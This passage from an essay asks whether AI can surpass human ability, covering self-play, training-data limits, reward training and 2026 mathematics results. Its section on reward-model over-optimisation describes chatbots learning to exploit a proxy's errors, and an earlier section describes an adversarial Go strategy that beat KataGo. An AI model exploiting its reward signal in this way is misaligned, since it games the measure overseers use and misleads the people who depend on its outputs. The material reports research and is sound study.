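This may be why the third chess model, capped at 1,500, did not rise above its cap. Zhang and colleagues think its training games lacked diversity. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated one in the same way. In positions common enough to compare, the players' choices did vary less as the cap rose, which is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it. Both successful models also levelled off at around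 1,500, so the limit may come from using a small network that plays without seeing the board.

Lichess gives newcomers a rating of 1,500, which is far below master level. Zhang and colleagues say that their result shows a model removing errors, and that it is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert.

### Combining what different people know

Later work extended the idea from voting to specialisation. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, so that no model could already have read about it. They simulated experts who each knew some facts about this world and held false beliefs about others, then trained language models on text generated from those experts.

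In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and wrong, independently, about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about most facts, but their errors differed, so the right answer usually still got more votes than any other.

Abreu and colleagues then let experts specialise. Each knew as little as 1% of the facts, and most wrote mainly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. This result doesn't require independent errors, and the setup resembles real writing more than the voting experiment does. Most people are wrong about tax law, for example, but tax lawyers write most of the text about it. The mechanism fails on subjects where uninformed people write more than experts do.

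The hardest test required facts that no expert knew. One expert might know who founded a company, and another where that founder was born, but nobody would know the birthplace of the company's founder. A model trained on the separate facts and 80,000 worked examples of such combinations answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Varying the wording of the training text raised this to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step before answering, it got more than 60% right.

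So a model can outdo each of its sources by removing their independent errors, by relying on whoever knows the subject, and, less reliably, by combining facts that nobody had combined before. None of these methods corrects an error that everyone shares. In 1900, for example, nearly every physicist assumed that time passes at the same rate for all observers, so a vote among them would have repeated the error.

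### How much text is left

All these methods need text, and the supply is finite. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read. Their 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the same text more than once. They projected that developers would train on the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if past growth continued.

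A person reading eight hours a day would need about five million years to read 300 trillion tokens. But Meta had already trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion in 2024, and a training set of that size would reach the 300 trillion limit after only a little more than four doublings.

Genewein and colleagues think this "data wall" could hold back progress, because models have been growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on. Images, audio and especially video would provide more training data, although people may not produce those fast enough either. Genewein and colleagues think that with machine-generated data, the shortage might slow progress rather than stop it, if developers avoid the degeneration that can follow when models train naively on their own output.

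The point at which text runs out has no special connection with the human level. How capable a model is by then depends on how much it has learned from each page, and current methods learn far less per page than people do. By common estimates, a child of thirteen has heard fewer than 100 million words, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of what Llama 3 read. The shortage of text therefore limits one way of improving models. If developers found a method even a tenth as efficient as children's learning, they would have more text than they could use.

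### The abstraction barrier

Abreu and colleagues point out that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar gap under the name "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form basic new ones from raw observation.

They illustrate it by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton onward. They find it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. People extracted the concept of force from experience over centuries and wrote it down, and today's models learned it from that writing.

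If the barrier is real, the rapid rise in test scores reflects how quickly machines are learning what people already know, and it would be a mistake to project the same progress onto what people have yet to discover. Any single system might then stay near the human level in the quality of its ideas and surpass people only in speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of such systems might still outperform large groups of people.

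The hypothesis comes from one of the paper's authors, Alexander Lerchner, who bases it on a philosophical argument about consciousness. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) holds that a physical process counts as symbolic computation only under someone's description. An experiencing agent must first divide continuous physical reality into a finite set of meaningful states, and a computer cannot do that for itself.

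Even if this is right about meaning, it isn't clear why it should limit performance. A network that sorts its camera images into useful categories makes good predictions with them whether or not it has experiences, and whether or not a philosopher would call the categories concepts. If machines only simulate forming concepts, that is no reason to think the simulation would work worse. The barrier is better treated as an empirical claim about how present systems learn.

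The thought experiment is weaker evidence for that claim than it looks, because writers before Newton lacked both the concept of universal gravitation and most of the relevant observations. They had no measurements of electric currents, and nobody had yet found the small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that general relativity later explained. The data-processing inequality implies that no mind, however original, could recover facts about the world that had left no trace in what it read. No person living in 1650 could have arrived at general relativity either. A fairer test would give the machine what Newton had, including Kepler's laws and Galileo's work on falling bodies, and ask it to take the step Newton took next.

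Some researchers think current models would also fail this test. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on how AI systems might form new basic concepts, reports Zahavy's argument that language models struggle with the kind of leap that led from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity. In such a leap, a scientist proposes an explanation that the existing framework has no terms for. The paper also cites the economist W. Brian Arthur's view that technological innovation consists largely of recombining existing components, principles and practices. If Arthur is right, a machine that could never form a new basic concept might still do most of what inventors do.

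Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results from 2026 includes a proof from OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a proof checker can verify. Correct new proofs are hard to reconcile with the view that models only pass on what people already know. They are much weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because a new proof can rely entirely on existing concepts. They also don't isolate the effect of human data, because developers now train such systems by reward as well.

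### Models trained on old text

Researchers have begun to build something close to the model in the thought experiment. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on text published before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes the training set as 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. When asked about the future, the model produced answers in which a second world war was doubtful and 2026 was a world of steamships, railways and penny novels.

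*Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model for classical Chinese trained from scratch on historical text, and notes that several other groups have trained models this way. It does not count MonadGPT among them, because MonadGPT is a modern model given further training on old writing. That method produces a convincing period style but no real knowledge cutoff, because the model still has its modern knowledge.

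One way to study such models is to measure how well they predict text written after their cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces TypewriterLM, gives the average penalty in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character.

| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 19% |
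| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 30% |
| Talkie (base) | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 42% |

Every model predicts later text less well. The size of the increase in difficulty doesn't measure the ideas each model lacks, because Llama 3.1, in the last row, has only a few years of writing beyond its cutoff, yet its penalty rises as much as Talkie's. The model with the oldest cutoff also has the smallest increase. Differences in style, subject or text quality could account for a good part of these figures.

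*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Talkie's base model leads in every category when the paper scores models by the probability they give to authentic period answers. But Talkie is weak on questions of knowledge. In a second set of scores, which includes leading modern systems, its two versions score 20 and 23 on these questions. Qwen2.5 7B, a small modern model, scores 26, while Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash score 94 and 98.

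Neither study tried the thought experiment of having a model derive a later discovery, though the models' cutoffs would allow it. TypewriterLM's cutoff falls between special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915, and Talkie's falls eight years before the discovery of nuclear fission.

But a failure would be hard to interpret. The thought experiment assumes as much text as modern models use, and Talkie's training set is nearly 60 times smaller than Llama 3's. Talkie does worse than a small modern model on factual questions, so it would probably fail to derive general relativity whether or not there is an abstraction barrier. A success would be much more informative, provided that Talkie's developers could show that no later text had slipped into the training data.

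## Can machines generate the experience that people cannot supply?

A system that produces its own training data does not depend on how much people have written or on what they already know. But it needs a way to determine which of its attempts succeeded. In board games the rules determine this, and games were the first clear demonstration that a machine can exceed human ability without human examples.

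### Go without human games

DeepMind's original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, received only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) described its training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess about what to play. It also estimates who will win. Training then repeats a loop:

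1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network favours or that have led to good positions so far. The share of the exploration each move receives becomes a second, better-informed set of probabilities.
2. The program picks its move from this second set and plays on against itself until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
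3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess moves closer to the result of the search, and its estimate of the winner moves closer to the actual outcome.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

Apart from a small term that discourages extreme weights, the error that training reduces at each position is:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, p(a) is the network's first guess for move a, and π(a) is the search's probability for that move. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it leads to strong positions and devotes half its exploration to it. Training then pushes the network's 10% towards 50%. The next search starts from this better guess and can concentrate on the moves that follow.

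The loop adds information beyond the network's own guesses, because the search works out consequences that the first guess missed and the rules determine the final result. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first guess and 5,185 when it used search. By the Elo formula, that gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals online. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. It predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, so in this case copying people held the system back.

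A year later, AlphaZero applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and in a match of 1,000 games it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. The four-hour figure somewhat understates the computing involved, since DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. The full nine-hour run produced 44 million of them, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

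### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Later work found a serious weakness in programs of this kind. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, a free program that learned Go mainly by playing itself. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

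In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) then tried three defences, including repeated training against such attacks. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three defences.

Self-play gives a program experience of the positions its own play leads to, and KataGo's play seldom led to these rings. The result also shows a weakness in Elo ratings, which rank all players on a single scale. KataGo has a huge lead over opponents who play normally, and a professional might lose nearly every ordinary game to it, yet an amateur who knows the trick wins nearly every time.

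### What the method needs

Go suits this method because its rules serve as both a simulator and a verifier. A program can use them to work out exactly what position follows each move, with almost no computation, and to determine who has won. The method also works best where answers are easier to check than to find. Otherwise a system spends as much effort checking its practice answers as it would have spent solving the problem some other way.

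The Jacobian conjecture shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. According to the conjecture, a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain quantity calculated from its derivatives is a non-zero constant. Mathematicians had failed to settle it for 87 years when, in July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions. He said he had found it using the company's model Claude Fable 5. To check the counterexample, a computer only has to calculate this quantity and confirm that two different inputs give the same output.

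DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) uses the gap directly. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best versions go into the model's next prompt. This is Ashby's variation and selection, but the variations come from a language model, whose guesses are far better than chance. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best comparable method, dating from 1969, needed 49. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

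*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out, however, that the great majority of open mathematical problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object such as a graph or a polynomial to test. The solution is to write the proof in a language that a computer can check.

### The case for an "era of experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the same approach can extend to the open world. They point out that human data cannot contain discoveries that people have not made. They expect future systems to learn mostly from their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on measurable consequences such as exam results, energy use or a patient's resting heart rate.

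Silver and Sutton object to having people score answers before seeing their results, because a system then cannot learn a strategy that its judges undervalue. For example, an expert who reads an odd recipe may reject it, even though someone who tasted the cake would have liked it. Silver and Sutton's main example of a machine successfully generating its own experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

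However, the examples that worked best all had a fast and reliable verifier, which many real-world tasks lack. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) observes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to a proof checker. A system could practise treating patients in simulation, but it would learn only what the simulator gets right, and trials on real patients are slow and may hurt them. Silver and Sutton make a good case that experience can take a system beyond human data, but they have not shown that experience will be as easy to get in other fields as it is in Go.

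### Does reward training add new abilities?

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models start from human text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier provides the reward. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what the base model could already do occasionally.

Yue and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

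pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems. Reward training raises the chance to 70% on seven of them but lowers it to zero on the other three. The average scores are then:

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 49% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

Training a model with rewards makes it far more useful, but the base model usually solves more problems given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could already produce them. Training a model on worked solutions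 from a stronger model did expand the range of problems it could solve.

One reply is that some of the base models' successes were luck. Many of the mathematics problems have a short numerical answer, which a model can reach by faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct. The reward-trained model then stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts. But they used another language model to judge the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurately it did so. The reply is also weaker for programming problems, where it is hard to pass a good set of tests by chance.

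Another reply is that earlier researchers stopped training too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of problems. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. But on some mathematics tests the range of problems the model could solve shrank, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

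Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented operations on strings of letters, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and taught a model each one separately. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then enabled the model to handle longer chains than those it had trained on, whereas imitating correct examples of the same pairs did not. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) help reconcile the findings in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. In their controlled tests, reinforcement learning added real ability only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do.

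The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one also matters less as tasks get longer. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in 10^30 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will succeed about 37% of the time. The solution was "already in" the base model only in the sense that every equation is already in Ashby's cubic centimetre of air.

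The controlled studies suggest that short reward training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes a model more reliable at using skills it already has, while longer training on well-chosen problems can build new skills from old ones. Most of this evidence comes from small models. Outsiders cannot repeat Yue's comparison on the leading systems of 2026 without access to their base models, so nobody outside the companies knows how much reward training has added to those systems' abilities.

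### When models learn from their own output

Training on machine-made data can also make a model worse. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. Each generation was less varied than the one before. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

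Sampling alone can cause this. If a word makes up one in a thousand words, a sample of a thousand words will miss it 37% of the time. A model trained on that sample won't learn to use the word, and later models trained on its output can't recover it. Rare facts and unusual styles are the first to disappear for the same reason.

But in these experiments each generation's output largely replaced the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, then tested both replacing old data and adding to it. In a simple statistical model where they could calculate the answer, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulated, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times its original value. Experiments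 with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast. Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since they can keep using human data from the web each time they train a model.

A model that avoids collapse may still fail to improve. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, shows that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues found that even an imperfect verifier can make synthetic data useful again by rejecting bad examples.

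The data-processing inequality implies that a model's unfiltered output contains no information about the world that the model did not already have. A verifier can add information by checking that output. If it picks the one correct answer out of 100 equally likely ones, it supplies 6.6 bits. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and did not collapse, because the rules of Go determined the winner of each one. If the verifier is another language model with the same false beliefs, it will not catch the errors they share.

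### The Erdős problems

The strongest recent evidence comes from mathematics, where Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, can act as the verifier. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small section of Lean's code, the kernel, checks the logic for gaps. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

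Companies choose which successes to announce, so a list of solved problems does not show the success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to avoid this. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It had to supply a proof or disproof in Lean, and a separate checker compared this with a trusted copy of the statement so that the model could not change the question without being noticed.

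In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other leading models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved two of these five on every attempt and the other three in a third to a half of attempts. All 172 attempts on other problems failed, so repetition helped only a little at this scale. By the end of October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or machines had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through a mass release of proofs by OpenAI.

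These are the best-controlled of the year's results, because an outside organisation ran the tests and reported the failures. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean. Checking a proof in Lean also does not measure its originality. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed.

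### Navier–Stokes

In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations. The proof concludes that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force, which Clay's rules allow, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 2,000 years to read that much text.

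Lean accepted a formal version of the proof, and three days after the announcement Clay said that the problem had apparently been settled, though it would not rush its own review. The 166-page written proof is less secure. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared it with the Lean code and found differences. In one lemma, the written proof controls the size of a function by using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. They conclude that the Lean check doesn't show the written proof to be right, but they don't claim that it is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

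It is also unclear how much the system relied on people's work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had spent almost a year on closely related problems and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models. In a later Hindustan Times article, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI says its own internal investigation found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training.

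In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a breakdown with no outside force. They have not yet released a file of numerical data that a key step requires, so nobody else can fully check the result.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, and that most results took about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. That suggests a success rate of around 9%, but this is rough because a family isn't the same as a problem and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

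Lean has checked many of the proofs, but not all. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and reports that the company revised 14 other manuscripts.

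Reports differ on whether outsiders have endorsed the collection. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians has confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with the withdrawals. Engadget also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who advises that the claim that single agents solved these problems in one go should be treated as unverified until others can use the model. Verifying a theorem in Lean does not reveal how much help the model had in proving it.

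### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

Two further announcements concern Millennium problems. In October OpenAI claimed to have solved half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, chosen by OpenAI, checked that the Lean code matched the problem and accepted it in November. They published about a million lines of code. The 1,147-page written proof remains unpublished, and the physicists do not claim to understand it fully. The other half, the mass gap, is still open.

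On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. If the proof is correct, one of OpenAI's October claims is also true, because it is a weaker form of the hypothesis.

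This is unusually strong evidence that the theorem is true, but nobody has read the whole argument, and Alpöge has not released the written version. Hindustan Times reports that he guided Claude by choosing the approach and steering the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He says Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps.

These results go well beyond recalling known answers, but they are only limited evidence that machines have gone far beyond what people could do. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that mathematicians had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten mathematicians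 like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Taken literally, that is roughly 100 person-years of expert work, about a thousandth of DeepMind's bar for superintelligence. A single system that did as much work on each of hundreds of problems in a few weeks would come much closer, but most of the evidence that one has done so still comes from the company that built it.

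## Do the goals and tests that people write set the ceiling?

One argument for a human ceiling is that a system whose targets all come from people can't go beyond what people can specify or recognise. Machines' achievements with data they generated themselves don't refute this argument, because although mathematics has proof checkers, in most fields people still have to set the goal and judge the result.

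The argument combines three claims: people choose what a machine aims at, people's scores determine what training can improve, and people can confirm only what they can judge. Each claim is mostly true, but each describes a different limit.

The goal people give a machine determines what it uses its ability for, but not how much ability it has. Samuel's checkers program had only the goal he gave it, but it learned to beat him. Stating a goal can also take far less ability than achieving it. Someone who knows no biology can ask for a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

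The scores used in training can limit how capable a system becomes. Reinforcement learning improves a system only in ways that the score measures, so if judges can't tell a good legal argument from an excellent one, training on their marks won't favour the excellent one. But this limit applies only to what the system learns from those marks, and it may learn more from text, from playing against itself or from the results of its actions.

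People's ability to check a machine's answers limits how far they can use or trust it. Suppose a system correctly predicts that a new tax will cause a recession in 30 years. If nobody can check its reasoning, and it has no record of success on similar questions, a government has no good grounds for acting on the prediction. But judging a result is often easier than producing it. A spectator who could never play like a grandmaster can still see which grandmaster won. When developers use human judgement as the training score, what people can check also limits the machine's ability.

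### Can a simple goal produce general ability?

Silver and Sutton's case for an era of experience builds on a bolder claim they made in 2021 with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. Their paper *Reward is Enough* proposed that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence, including perception, memory, language and social skill, without a separate objective for each.

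One of their examples is a squirrel whose only reward is to avoid hunger. To do well, it has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried the nuts, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Another is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which would do better if it understood what people said about their dinner plans and could persuade children to make less mess. On this view, the difficulty comes from the environment, so an agent rewarded for winning at Go becomes skilled only at Go because its environment contains nothing else to learn.

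The main weakness of the hypothesis is that the paper gives no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need. Natural selection is an encouraging precedent, since it favoured only survival and reproduction and yet produced people who do number theory, but it took more than three billion years. A robot that began with random movements might break a lot of dishes before it learned to put them away. Pretraining a model to predict the next fragment of a word avoids much of this trial and error. This very simple objective also produced translation, programming and conversation without a separate goal for each, but only because people had written text rich enough to learn from.

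Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a single number is a poor guide for an agent that must balance conflicting aims, such as speed and safety. They also thought it dangerous to build powerful systems that maximise one number.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel and colleagues, 2021), which Singh and Precup co-wrote, raises a more technical objection. It proved that some tasks have no suitable reward of the standard kind, which depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a driver passes through two towns and should keep to the same side of the road in both, though either side will do. The total reward for driving on the left in both towns plus the total for driving on the right in both equals the sum for the two ways of switching sides, because each sum counts each side in each town once. If both consistent choices earn the maximum,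 both inconsistent ones must earn it too, so the reward doesn't favor consistency. A reward that also depended on which side the driver used in the first town would solve the problem.

Both objections are mainly about whether people can express what they want. A system could still become very capable while pursuing a goal its makers wrote badly.

### Over-optimisation

For chatbots, developers usually get the score from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model only approximates what people want, and the chatbot can learn to exploit its errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

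Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on labels from that model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the true score of its outputs.

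The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which expresses how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. With d as the square root of that divergence, two formulas fitted the true score R:

Best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

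In the "best of n" method, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Here α measures how quickly true quality rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. Under the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers per question (n) | Distance d | True score |
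|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge". From a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower true score. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes. The model used to define the true score rated that answer slightly above the sponge, so it was fallible too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people really want.

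Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both following bell curves with an average of zero. An answer with a proxy score of s then has an expected true quality of:

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. In that case, the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues think that when the true score does fall, the cause is mostly answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may give a high score to an enormously long one.

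None of this means that the peak is at the human level. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Developers can also stop before the decline or collect fresh judgements as the model changes. A 6-billion-parameter language model started higher than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance. This is mild evidence that more capable models don't exploit a proxy sooner, though it comes from only two sizes.

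### How far more human judgements would help

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and colleagues, found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results, but another simple curve fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for the rise and fall.

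Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, a system chooses among possible answers whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It has M comparisons to learn from, and it may move at most K from its starting behaviour, as measured by KL. Its average gain in true quality then can't exceed:

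σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and the logarithm is natural. The formula takes whichever limit is lower, so beyond a certain point further optimisation is useless without more comparisons. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, a million allow 5.4 and a billion allow 6.5. The limit rises slowly because each comparison involves only two answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as N grows.

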